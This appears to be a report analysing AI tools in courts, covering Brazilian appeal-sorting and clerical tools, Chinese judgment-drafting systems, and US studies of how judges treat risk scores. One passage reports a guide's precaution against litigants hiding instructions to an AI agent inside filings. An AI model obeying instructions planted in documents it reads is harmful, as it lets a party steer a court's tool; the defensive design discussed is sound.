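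The analyst's check isn't an individualized hearing, because the analyst has no power to decide the case. The Court said in 2021 that the justices also confirm VICTOR's work when they consider each case, but they have very little time to do so. According to the law firm BMA, the Court issued about 60,000 decisions in the first half of 2026, of which panels or the full court made a little over 11,000. Individual justices made the other 49,000 or so, which would be about 37 per justice every working day if eleven justices shared them equally.

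### How often the suggestions are right

The Court and the researchers have published accuracy figures for VICTOR that measure different things. The Court's 2018 management report, which the Portulans Institute cites, gives 94.13% for identifying document types. *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in Brazil's courts, cites the Court's launch announcement for a figure of 95%. It presents this as the accuracy of the whole process, but the figure is so close to 94.13% that it may be the same measurement. The figures for themes are lower.

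| Date | What the test measured | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Braz and colleagues | Type of document | 84% |
| 2018, the Court | Type of document | 94.13% |
| 2018, the Court, cited by Belli and colleagues | Not clear | 95% |
| 2020, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Theme | 89.6% |
| 2025, the Court, answering Coelho | Theme, busiest themes only | about 90% |

The 2020 result is an average F1 score, which combines the share of the program's suggestions that are right with the share of a theme's appeals that it finds. Scores varied widely between themes. The program scored 98.7% on Theme 800, which covers appeals from small-claims courts, but only 74.5% on Theme 339, the third lowest of the 28. Theme 339 is the Court's 2010 ruling that brief reasons are enough. VICTOR is therefore likely to sort the appeals of litigants who appeal because the court below ignored an important argument,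 and the research version scored unusually low on this theme.

All these scores measure agreement with labels that people had assigned. If staff regularly put some unusual kind of appeal under the wrong theme, the program would learn to do the same, and the test would count the error as correct. The Portulans Institute reports that the Court trained VICTOR on appeals from 2014 to 2017, and the law and the way lawyers write have changed since.

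VICTOR also covers only a small part of the Court's case law. It began with 27 or 28 themes, while the Court's numbering of themes had reached 1,466 by mid-2026. It automatically stops making suggestions for themes that rarely come up. Coelho worries that litigants can't find out which themes these are, or whether their own case falls under one. But when VICTOR makes no suggestion, the analyst has to read the appeal without one, which is probably safer for the party. An appeal on a rare question is in greater danger when it shares its vocabulary with a common theme.

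Lawyers can't easily challenge VICTOR's suggestions, because the Supreme Federal Court doesn't tell them when it has used the tool. The Court told Coelho that it publishes no account of the tool's errors because VICTOR only makes suggestions. Ferrari and colleagues report that the CNJ's 2025 rules on AI require a tool's output to be open to challenge, but that the CNJ does not supervise the Court.

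### What a 10% error rate could mean over a year

The Court received about 72,000 appeals in 2019. If VICTOR suggested a theme for half of them, or 36,000, and the 90% accuracy applied to all of these suggestions, it would make 3,600 wrong suggestions a year. The number that affect a party depends on how many the analysts catch, which also has to be assumed here.

| Wrong suggestions that analysts catch (assumed) | Appeals left under the wrong theme each year |
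|---|---|
| 99% | 36 |
| 95% | 180 |
| 80% | 720 |
| 50% | 1,800 |

Many of these appeals would have failed anyway. If we also assume that one in ten would have ended differently under the right theme, 72 parties a year would still get the wrong result after analysts catch 80% of the errors.

Analysts who sort appeals without software also make mistakes. If they put 3% of the same 36,000 appeals under the wrong theme, they would make 1,080 errors. In that case, VICTOR would reduce the number of errors if analysts caught more than 70% of its mistakes, and increase it if they caught fewer. The Court has published neither the error rate of unaided staff nor the share of VICTOR's mistakes that analysts catch.

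The Court adopted VICTOR to save time, but checking its suggestions for mistakes takes time. According to the figures from the launch, the tool would save about 22,000 hours every six months. That is all the time staff spent on sorting, so VICTOR could save that much only if nobody checked its suggestions. Coelho asks how much time is left to save if people still review everything. If checking a case took 10 minutes, compared with the 31 minutes sorting originally took, staff would spend 7,000 hours on 42,000 cases and save 15,000. That would still be a large gain, but it depends on 10 minutes being enough to notice that an appeal is unusual.

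According to Belli and colleagues, an analyst using VICTOR usually asks only whether an appeal depends on the issue the system suggests, instead of asking which legal issue, if any, the appeal depends on. They consider this task much simpler and think people are well suited to it. It is also quicker, but an analyst who already has an issue in mind may look for signs that the appeal fits it and miss a second issue that the appeal raises. Automation bias would make this more likely.

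### Grouping appeals without a list of themes

VICTOR matches appeals to questions that the Supreme Federal Court has already defined. The STJ's ATHOS system has no list of defined questions. It groups similar appeals, and staff look through the groups for a question that the court could decide once for everybody. In 2023 the Supreme Federal Court introduced VitórIA, a tool comparable to ATHOS. The Portulans Institute reports that it helped to identify 4 new themes that year and 19 in 2024, several of them about municipal teachers' pay.

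A bad group of appeals does less harm at this stage than a bad label from VICTOR. Judges still have to choose lead cases, publish the question and vote on it, so lawyers have a chance to object. The harm comes later if staff use the group as a list of appeals to suspend, because some of the appeals may resemble the others only in wording.

Another STJ tool, Sócrates, is more closely involved in individual decisions. It picks out the legal provisions an appeal relies on. According to Coelho, it also presents the applicable law and precedents and suggests a draft ruling. If an appeal relies on two statutes and Sócrates finds only one, the judge can still read about the other in the file, but the draft gives the judge no reason to look for it.

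Finding the argument in an appeal is difficult partly because appeals are so long. *GLARE* (2024), a research project on matching appeals to the STJ's themes, collected 7,967 appeals that experts had assigned to 190 themes. The appeals averaged 4,672 words and the longest had almost 68,000, while a theme is a short description. An STJ rule change of July 2026 may help. According to a BMA bulletin, parties will have to include a summary in their documents for screening, and the court's president will set the details. A party could use the summary to explain at the start why its case is different, but a lawyer who copies a standard summary would make the case look even more like the others.

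### How a party shows that its case is different

The Civil Procedure Code lets a party remove its case from the group. When a court suspends a case to wait for a lead case, it must notify the parties. A party can then ask for its case to continby showing that it raises a different question. The patient with the unauthorized oil, for example, could point to the wording of the theme and to evidence that the product has none of the three authorizations. The judge decides after giving the other side five days to respond, and the party can appeal a refusal.

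A party whose appeal a lower court has already dismissed under a theme has fewer options. It can ask a panel of the same court to review the dismissal, and under the Code the judge responsible can't just repeat the original reasons. But if the panel unanimously finds the request clearly unfounded, it fines the party between 1% and 5% of the value of the case. The STJ decided in 2020 that parties can't use a *reclamação*, a direct complaint to a higher court, to argue that a lower court has misapplied an STJ ruling on repeated appeals. The Supreme Federal Court accepts such complaints about its own themes, but only after the party has tried every ordinary appeal.

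The Code's rules on reasons require a judge who applies a precedent to show that the case fits it, so the burden isn't entirely on the party. In practice, a judge who hasn't noticed any difference will write that the case fits, and the party then has to prove otherwise. That takes a lawyer who knows the exact wording of the theme and acts quickly.

Neither the top courts nor the CNJ appears to publish how often these requests succeed. Belli and colleagues report that the Supreme Federal Court receives more and more direct complaints (*reclamações*) that lower courts have violated its rulings. In the first half of 2026, one of its two panels decided 2,614 of them, or 30% of its cases, according to BMA. Parties evidently dispute the use of precedents often, but the number of complaints is a weak substitute for a success rate because they also cover other matters and the total doesn't show how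 many succeeded. Even a success rate would be hard to interpret, since a rate of only 2% could mean that the sorting is very accurate or that the judges review it as quickly as the analysts do.

### When the batch includes the summons

Software also sorts cases in the trial courts, before the defendant knows they exist. Pernambuco's state court uses a tool called ELIS for the city of Recife's suits to collect unpaid taxes. ELIS checks each new claim for incorrect data, debts too old to collect and filing in the wrong court, and it can prepare the first order. The court says ELIS sorts about 80,000 cases in 15 days, while staff would need a year and a half to sort 70,000.

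The taxpayer bears more of the risk of error than the city. If ELIS wrongly rejects a claim, the city finds out and can object. If it fails to detect that a debt is too old, the suit goes ahead without the taxpayer's knowledge, and the taxpayer can raise the point only after receiving a summons.

Clerks in Fortaleza use MIDAS, a tool that groups similar rulings, to prepare summonses and other documents. In the 2025 pilot of 43,614 documents, clerks with the tool produced 37% more a day than those without it. Pierri and colleagues argue that errors in MIDAS, unlike those of other court AI, don't directly affect the outcome of a case or the parties' rights. They say a badly formed group may waste time, but the clerk remains in control.

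Their own example, a batch of ten summonses in debt cases, gives a reason to doubt this. A summons tells the defendant about the case and starts the time limit for a reply, which is 15 days in ordinary civil cases. If the defendant doesn't reply, the judge can generally treat the claimant's version of the facts as true. A defendant who gets the wrong letter, or none, can therefore lose without a hearing.

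Some clerical mistakes arise only when orders are grouped, as they are in MIDAS. Suppose nine of the ten orders in a batch call for a standard letter, while the tenth, in almost the same words, tells the clerk to send a bailiff because the defendant is in prison. A clerk who reads only one of the nine and treats all ten alike will send the tenth defendant a letter that may never arrive. Pierri and colleagues would expect the clerk to notice the difference, but MIDAS saves time because the clerk does the analysis once instead of ten times. The pilot's estimated saving is 4 minutes per document, so spending 2 minutes rereading each order would halve it.

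About 16% of the rulings that went to the MIDAS group were judgments, and official notice of a judgment starts the time limit for an appeal. Under Brazilian law, a case is invalid without a proper summons, and a defendant who lost by default can object on this ground even when the winner is already collecting the money. By then, however, the court may have frozen the defendant's bank account.

The pilot didn't measure the quality of the documents, so nobody knows whether MIDAS causes more of these errors or fewer. Clerks who repeat the same steps all day also make mistakes, and preparing ten letters from one template might prevent some of them. The claim about errors rests only on how the tool works. The court could test it by comparing how many summonses from each group came back undelivered, or how many a judge later annulled. The comparison would be reasonably fair because the court assigned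 the rulings at random.

### What grouping does for people with ordinary cases

The people who run these systems defend them as both faster and fairer. Miranda, in a University of Brasília dissertation, describes how the Supreme Federal Court tries to decide appeals quickly and equally by passing them through a series of filters that produce standard drafts, which other staff then review. The equality argument is strong. Without grouping, two teachers with the same contract in the same town could get opposite rulings on the same pay rule from different judges. Each would have had an individual hearing, but the one who lost would have good reason to call the result unjust.

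Grouping can also improve the hearing. A teacher with a small claim could rarely afford to argue a constitutional question as thoroughly as the lawyers and outside groups in a lead case do. Staff grouped appeals by hand long before the Court had VICTOR, and Belli and colleagues note that manual grouping becomes more complex, and possibly more prone to error, as caseloads grow. The Court told Coelho that VICTOR had made theme assignment better and more balanced, but it gave no figures.

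Batching shortens the wait for people with routine claims only some of the time. Once a top court has answered the legal question that a group of cases shares, a new claimant can get a ruling quickly. Until then, everyone in the group waits for the lead case, including people whose own cases are ready for judgment. Batching may also have lengthened the wait for routine documents in Fortaleza.

Treating like cases alike also requires noticing when a case is different. If VICTOR really saved 15,000 hours on routine appeals every six months, the Court could use 1,000 of them to give 2,000 appeals a second reading of half an hour each. It could choose appeals with scores close to 0.5 and those in which a party says its case is different. The Court also told Coelho that it keeps a record of VICTOR's suggestions, so it could count how often analysts reject them for each theme.

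## Do reasons drafted by AI still explain the decision?

A language model can write respectable legal reasons for a result the judge has already chosen. Those reasons may be good enough to survive an appeal, but they explain the decision only if the judge actually decided on those grounds. Researchers have published very little on how often that is true. In the most relevant study, from Shenzhen, two legal scholars tested their main worry in an experiment and got mixed results.

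### Decide, draft, revise

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a Chinese court's systematic use of a language model to generate judicial opinions. They think this may be the first such use anywhere. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Because the model works from the judge's decision, it can write reasons for requiring a borrower to repay a loan or for the opposite, depending on what the judge decided.

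Liu and Li combined this case study with a review of behavioural research and an experiment on real judges. They argue that the process may amplify a judge's errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes. A judge might form a view after a quick look at the file, ask for reasons and receive two fluent pages of support. The pages contain no new evidence, but the judge may well feel surer after reading them. This differs from automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's mistake, because the mistake starts with the judge. The model can make it worse even if every fact and statute in the draft is correct, so a test of the software's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

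The experiment gave only "mixed evidence", so the effect is still a plausible prediction. In an interview for HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu said that with such a convenient tool "you may be less likely to write and think thoroughly".

Liu and Li expect the three steps to stay the same however good the models become, because judges are accountable for judgments and machines are not. Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, took the same position in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). He told the national legislature that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. But being accountable for a judgment doesn't stop a judge from asking for the model's view first, as some judges in the Pakistani trial seem to have done.

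Shenzhen's system also enters the case earlier than the three steps suggest. Newsgd reports that it analyses the facts, picks out key issues and compares the parties' statements during the hearing. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, said it had found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions at the trial and helped to resolve a long dispute in a single hearing. The parties benefited because they could respond to the inconsistencies in court. But when software has helped to choose the issues, the judge's "initial decision" is not entirely independent of it.

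Liu has since helped write rules meant to keep the judge's decision first. Meng and Liu (2026) drafted the *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to AI agents in the courts, for a joint group that includes Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court. An agent is software that plans and carries out a task in several steps, and they warn that a judge might order one to "generate the judgment" and skip the fact-finding and legal reasoning. Under their rules, the judge must explicitly decide which evidence to accept, what happened, how the law applies and who wins, and the system must block requests for a one-click conclusion. The need for software to enforce this order suggests that accountability alone is not enough to keep judges deciding first.

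The guide also says that, in principle, agents should not work directly from the parties' documents. Another step must first extract the relevant information in a structured form, partly because a litigant could hide instructions to the agent in a filing. This precaution is reasonable, but if the extraction leaves out an argument, the draft can't address it, and a judge who reads only the draft won't know that the party made it.

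### When an opinion "won't write"

The main objection to having AI draft the reasons is that judges sometimes discover a mistake by trying to write them. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write". A judge might leave a hearing convinced that a tenant should be evicted for unpaid rent, but see when setting out the dates in the judgment that the landlord went to court before the notice period had ended. Unable to find a convincing way around this, the judge would change the result.

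A model with the whole file might also notice the date, and might be more likely to do so than a tired judge. But if the judge asks only for reasons to evict, the draft may call the defect minor, rely on another ground or leave the date out. The judge would also have received a readable draft if they had asked for reasons in the tenant's favour. When both results are equally easy to write up, ease of writing no longer helps the judge tell a sound decision from a bad one.

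A judge who drafts a judgment might notice a problem while writing it. Newsgd reports that Shenzhen's system cut document preparation from an hour to less than five minutes. If the document is a judgment, the judge spends almost an hour less working through the case and would have to revise the draft carefully to make up for it.

How much this matters depends on how often writing changes a judge's mind, which nobody seems to have counted. Suppose a judge's first view is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the judge catches 3 of those mistakes when writing the reasons but only 1 when revising an AI draft. Using AI drafts would then lead to 2 more wrong decisions per 100 cases, or about 15 a year for a judge with 744 cases, the Shenzhen average in 2025. If judges caught just as many mistakes by revising as by writing, the objection would be much weaker.

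There is good reason to expect revision to expose fewer errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors of commission in AI-assisted legal drafting, such as a misquoted source or an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or fact. A reader can check an error of commission against the record because it is on the page. Nothing in the draft points to an omission, so a reader can find it only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. In the eviction case, the judge could confirm that every sentence of the draft was true and still miss the date.

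The model's ability to argue either side could also help the judge test a decision, because the judge could ask for the best reasons for each party before settling on a result. In a tenancy dispute, for example, if the tenant's version depends on a date that the landlord's version doesn't mention, the judge knows to check that date in the file. But reading two drafts takes longer than reading one, so a court that bought the tool for speed may not want judges to do this.

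The judge could also write the reasons first and then use the model to look for gaps. A judge writing in Judicature, a journal about the courts, describes testing generative AI for reviewing their own chambers' work, as well as for summarizing evidence and drafting factual findings. When judges write first, they still test their reasoning by putting it into words, and the model adds a second check, but this saves much less time than having the model write the draft.

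### Judges who decided first, and clerks who did the writing

Defenders of drafting tools can reply that judges often decided cases before writing their reasons even before these tools existed. Appeal panels commonly vote on a case and then assign one member to write the opinion, and trial judges often announce a result in court and give written reasons later. A judge who gets stuck while writing the reasons can still go back and change the result, but many judges must have been confident enough in their first view that writing only recorded it.

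Some courts don't require full written reasons. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts* (Milner, 2025) examines the rules in 42 such courts in the United States and the usual justifications for letting them write less. These include the claims that the courts mainly correct errors rather than develop the law, that judges can decide an appeal without writing, that clerks write most of the opinions anyway, and that writing slows the courts down. If judges can decide just as well without writing, a drafting tool takes over a task that isn't essential to judging.

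When a clerk writes the first draft of a judgment, the clerk is the one who notices a date that doesn't fit the reasoning, and the judge already has to rely on someone else's account of the case. A Brazilian judge with fifteen staff may therefore lose very little by replacing a clerk's draft with a model's. However, a clerk who can't make the reasons work can tell the judge. A court could set up a model to do the same by having it list the strongest objections to the proposed result before drafting the judgment, which would be more useful to the judge than a slightly better draft.

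Reasons that judges write themselves don't always reveal why they decided as they did, either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges and not GPT-4o, which applied precedent correctly.

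A judge swayed by sympathy is unlikely to list it among the legal grounds, so a judgment written without any software can also hide the real reason. Posner and Saran's result doesn't show that a drafting tool would solve this, because the model in their experiment decided the case, whereas the one in Shenzhen writes reasons for a decision that a judge has made. If sympathy produced that decision, the model would supply precedents to support it, and the judge wouldn't have to struggle to find them.

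The strongest practical argument for the tools is that some parties already get poorly reasoned judgments. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, McCormack (2026), a former chief justice of Michigan, argues that AI drafting assists judges and that people should worry more about overworked courts. A judge with no time may give three sentences of reasons or copy an old judgment and change the names. The losing party would probably be better off with a full AI draft that the judge has read and corrected.

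### What the losing party can tell from the judgment

Appeal courts usually review the reasons in a judgment without asking who drafted them. If the reasons apply the law correctly and fit the evidence, the decision stands. This is mostly sensible, because an argument is equally sound whether a judge, a clerk or a model wrote it, and the losing party can challenge it in the same way.

The approach works badly when the written ground isn't the one that persuaded the judge. Suppose a judge rejects a builder's claim for payment because the builder seemed to be lying about having finished the work. The model's draft rejects the claim because the builder sued too late, and the judge accepts this as a neater reason. The builder appeals, shows that the claim was in time and gets a new hearing before the same judge, who still thinks the builder was lying. The builder has spent perhaps a year disputing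 a point that didn't affect the decision, without yet having a chance to answer the suspicion of lying. A clerk's draft could cause the same problem, but a model can offer several plausible grounds within seconds.

Longer drafts might still improve the reasons by answering more of the parties' arguments. A model can list every argument in a 120-page pleading and write a paragraph on each, while a hurried judge might address two. That would help courts follow the Brazilian code's rule against leaving important arguments unanswered, and it would give the losing party more to check and challenge.

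But an answer to an argument is also supposed to show that the court considered it, and the Spanish court in *Ruiz Torija* gave no answer. Suppose a model had written a paragraph rejecting the tenant's argument, and the judges had signed the judgment without noticing that paragraph. The judgment would have contained an answer, but the judges would still have overlooked the argument, and the tenant would have no way to know.

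When a court adopts a drafting tool, its judgments will probably answer more of the parties' arguments. The number of arguments answered is an obvious measure of quality, but it becomes less reliable because the tool may answer arguments the judge never considered. To find out whether the judge considered them, a researcher also needs evidence of what the judge read, asked or changed.

### Three drafting tools in Brazil

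Brazil's courts have built tools that draft text at quite different points in a case. MARIA, which the Supreme Federal Court introduced in December 2024, is used late in a case. According to MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024), it summarizes the votes in which the justices explain their understanding of a case and puts the summary in the court's standard format. Ferrari and colleagues describe the output as draft summaries and headnotes, the short statements at the top of a published decision. The justices can edit the text and must validate it.

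MARIA drafts a headnote after the justices' reasons have been written, so those reasons have still been tested by writing them out. But a bad headnote can mislead busy lawyers and lower-court judges, who may read nothing else. The court also hoped to have MARIA write consolidated reports and find precedents. A justice would use those before reaching a decision, so an omission could affect the result.

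ASSIS, a tool at the state court of Rio de Janeiro, can write the reasons for a decision. It is connected to the court's case management system and works from the case file and existing case law. A judge asks it for a summary or draft decision, then reviews the text. Logos, which the STJ launched in February 2025, prepares draft rulings and assessments of cases. Ferrari and colleagues say it is meant to make decisions faster and more uniform, especially on repetitive questions. They don't specify which documents in an appeal it reads.

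The CNJ's 2025 rules on AI, which Ferrari helped to draft, require a person to review AI-generated text before it goes into a decision. Judges may not rely on AI output alone or ask generative AI what to decide, and the final reasoning must be human in substance as well as in form. A judge who asks ASSIS for reasons to reject a claim, agrees with every paragraph and signs has met the review requirement. Whether the reasoning is human in substance depends on what the judge worked out before or while reading the draft, which the signed document may not show.

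### Drafts from a judge's own earlier decisions

Of the three tools, only ASSIS is known to imitate a judge's earlier decisions. At its launch, MARIA summarized votes in the case at hand, which didn't require earlier ones, and Ferrari and colleagues' description of Logos mentions no such feature. Drafting from a judge's own work helps because the judge already knows the arguments, can check the draft quickly and is more likely to treat new claimants like earlier ones.

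AI-drafted reasons are more likely to go wrong when a case resembles earlier ones but differs in an important fact. Suppose a judge has rejected fifty claims for delayed flights because a storm had closed the airport. The fifty-first passenger says the airport had reopened and other airlines were flying. The airline, date and storm may all match the earlier cases, so a draft modelled on them could explain why the storm excuses the delay without addressing the passenger's argument. The judge might miss the omission because the draft would read like the judge's own writing, which people tend to skim.

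If the judge signs that draft, it joins the earlier decisions, and the next draft is based on fifty-one examples of the same reasoning. A court could limit this by leaving decisions that the tool drafted out of the tool's examples, or by including only those that the judge substantially revised. It could also have the tool show the earlier decision next to the new pleadings and mark the facts that differ. If the tool marked that the airport had reopened, the flight case would need only a minute of extra attention.

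### What was 70% complete in Suzhou

The figures courts publish for drafting tools are sometimes hard to interpret. In 2023 the Intermediate People's Court in Suzhou, in eastern China, tested a generative system on disputes over financial loans, employment and housing leases. The Asia Business Daily reported on the system under the headline *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings... Chinese Courts Claim "70% Accuracy"*, but in the article the 70% refers to the "completeness" of the judgments. The court claimed accuracy of more than 95% only for the sections that identify the parties and set out the facts.

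The article doesn't explain how the court measured completeness. It could be the share of required sections that the draft contained, the share of the text that judges kept, or the judges' impression of how finished the draft was. On the first measure, a draft with seven of ten required sections, all on the parties, claims and facts, would be 70% complete without any reasons. On the second, a judge who kept 70% of the text may have found it good or may not have read it closely.

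If the 95% refers to individual facts and errors are independent, only about 36% of judgments containing 20 names, dates and sums would be free of mistakes. Sections on the parties and facts are the easiest to draft, because much of the material is already in the court's records. In a contested case, the difficult part is deciding whose account to believe, and a draft can report both accounts accurately without helping the judge decide between them.

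AI models have improved greatly since 2023, so Suzhou's figures are a poor guide to the results a court could get today. Better models would raise the percentages, but the court would still need to explain what those percentages measure.

### The missing comparison

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare AI-assisted judgments with others in a way that bears on the duty to give reasons. Even the Pakistani trial didn't check judges' opinions against the parties' filings. No published study appears to count how many of the parties' arguments judgments answer before and after a court adopts a drafting tool, or to measure how much wording the court's judgments share. No one has published figures on how much judges change the drafts they receive.

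Most experiments test the model on its own. Posner and Saran had it decide a case without a judge. Computer scientists have built benchmarks that score models on the steps of writing a Chinese judgment. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, designed an experiment with six treatments to study whether requiring an AI clerk to reason from established legal doctrine constrains what it writes. They want to prevent ideological bias and manipulation by the parties, and they start from the view that the human judge "can only do so much". This work is useful, but a model that reasons well from doctrine could still be justifying the wrong result at a judge's request.

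The closest evidence on how people edit AI drafts comes from scientific abstracts. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters, or roughly ten words, in the AI-written abstracts and considered those closer to ready for submission. Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI-written abstracts more heavily. Judges are also experts and might do the same, but they normally know when a draft comes from a machine, and they are responsible for far longer texts under much more time pressure.

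Courts may already have records that could show how judges edit AI drafts. MercoPress reports that the Supreme Federal Court's system logs each use of MARIA and stores everything it generates, so researchers with access could compare the drafts with the published versions. They would have to look at what changed as well as how much, because inserting the word "not" may affect who wins more than correcting fifty commas.

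Software design could make such records more informative. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the way a tool presents its text affects how judges engage with it. A drafting tool could, for instance, ask the judge to enter the decisive ground and the losing party's best argument before it shows any draft. This would take a couple of minutes per case and make the judge do a little of the thinking that writing used to require. A researcher could later check whether the published reasons gave the ground the judge had entered.

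## Do judges follow the machine or overrule it?

Judges in US criminal courts often overrule risk scores. In the most closely studied places, judges went against 18% to 56% of recommendations, and seeing a score changed only a small share of their decisions. These findings are reassuring about scores, but they may not apply to drafting tools, because a judge who rejects a draft has to write new reasons for the decision, while ignoring a score takes no extra time. Hardly anyone has tested how often judges or other lawyers accept a faulty draft.

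### The bail trial in Wisconsin

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. The strongest evidence they found comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the first to test how a risk score affects judges by randomly choosing which cases they saw it in. At the first hearing after an arrest, judges there choose between cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released, and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

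The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risks of missing court and of a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and adds a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The table gives their results, with the last three rows calculated from their case counts.

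| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's own figures, 70% is how often judges who hadn't seen the PSA agreed with it, so none of that agreement can be deference. Judges can agree with the PSA without seeing it because both decisions depend on the person's criminal record and many cases are easy. Both also result in signature bonds in most cases, so they would agree about 57% of the time even if they were unrelated.

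The effect of seeing the PSA is the difference between the two columns, 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The recommendation therefore changed the decision in roughly 6 cases out of 100. In 70 of those cases the judge would have agreed with it anyway, so it changed about a fifth of the 30 decisions where the judge would have disagreed. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the share of people given cash bail hardly moved.

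The trial also tested whether the PSA led to better decisions. A judge errs by requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or by not requiring it from someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved under a signature bond, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare how often judges erred with and without the PSA. The two groups of cases are alike on average, so about the same share of people in each would have behaved well under a signature bond. If judges who saw the PSA gave signature bonds to fewer of these people, they must have required cash unnecessarily from correspondingly more of them.

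Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the PSA, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Judges who saw the PSA also didn't become clearly better at choosing which of its recommendations to reject. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people for whom it was unnecessary.

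These are interim results from about 40% of the cases enrolled, all in one county. An earlier report on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky. The trial may also understate the PSA's influence, because the same judges decided cases with and without it. They could have learned what raises its risk scores and applied that knowledge in the cases without it.

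### How Virginia's judges lost interest

In the early 2000s Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent crimes. If a person scored below a cut-off, the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Judges could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges kept 44% of the people with low scores out of jail and prison, and 16% of those with high scores.

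People with low scores usually have shorter criminal records, and judges would have treated many of them leniently anyway, so the 28-point difference between those rates doesn't measure the score's influence. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. As in Wisconsin, judges paid attention to the score but usually decided as they would have without it.

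Even that influence didn't last. The gap at the cut-off was widest in the first two years, then shrank, and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-scoring people whom judges kept out of jail and prison also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Both figures should have risen if judges were gradually coming to rely on the score without thinking. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges paid attention to the score at first because of training and its novelty, and may then have found it unhelpful. It was a weak guide, explaining less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended among people who had stayed out of jail and prison.

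Judges also had a legal reason to disagree with the score. Being under 30 added 13 points to it, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only 9. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long given them lighter sentences because they are less mature. Among people with similar scores and recommended sentences, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to keep those under 23 out of jail or prison. The under-23s' risk of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older people, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the score in every case.

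These overrides preserved a traditional sentencing value that the tool worked against. Other overrides are harder to defend. When the score was high, judges were about 3 points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. Judges who often override the tool are therefore still exercising discretion, but they may not be using it well.

### When a recommendation protects the judge

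Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended sentence. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely explanation is political. A judge who gives a lenient sentence risks a public outcry if the person reoffends, and a low score helps the judge defend the decision. Several judges described this to them in interviews.

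Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar effect in bail decisions. Judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that a recommendation shifts part of the blame for a mistake from the judge to the algorithm. This study is the best evidence that recommendations can strongly influence judges. It is compatible with the small average effects found elsewhere, since most cases aren't borderline.

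Drafting tools might have a similar effect, since a judge may feel safer signing a draft from the court's official system, as most colleagues do, than departing from it. But the judge's name is on the judgment, and the losing party can quote its mistakes in an appeal, so signing a bad draft may embarrass a judge more than following a bad score.

### Which judges gain from overruling

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges who override a score have useful information that the score lacks. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, and were much more willing to do so to release people than to detain them. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention before trial, and detained 12% of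 those recommended for release.

A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting them. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with what would have happened if the score had chosen the same number of people to release. They could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

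On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better, using information that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while judges who did worse put more weight on factors such as race. The judges who did worse also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

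This seems to contradict the Wisconsin trial, in which the score did worse than the judges. Different cut-offs may partly explain the conflict. In Wisconsin, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judges, and every unnecessary bail requirement counted as an error. Angelova and colleagues set the cut-off so that the score would release as many people as the judge did. They therefore tested only how well it ranked people, and a score can rank people well but still recommend bail too often.

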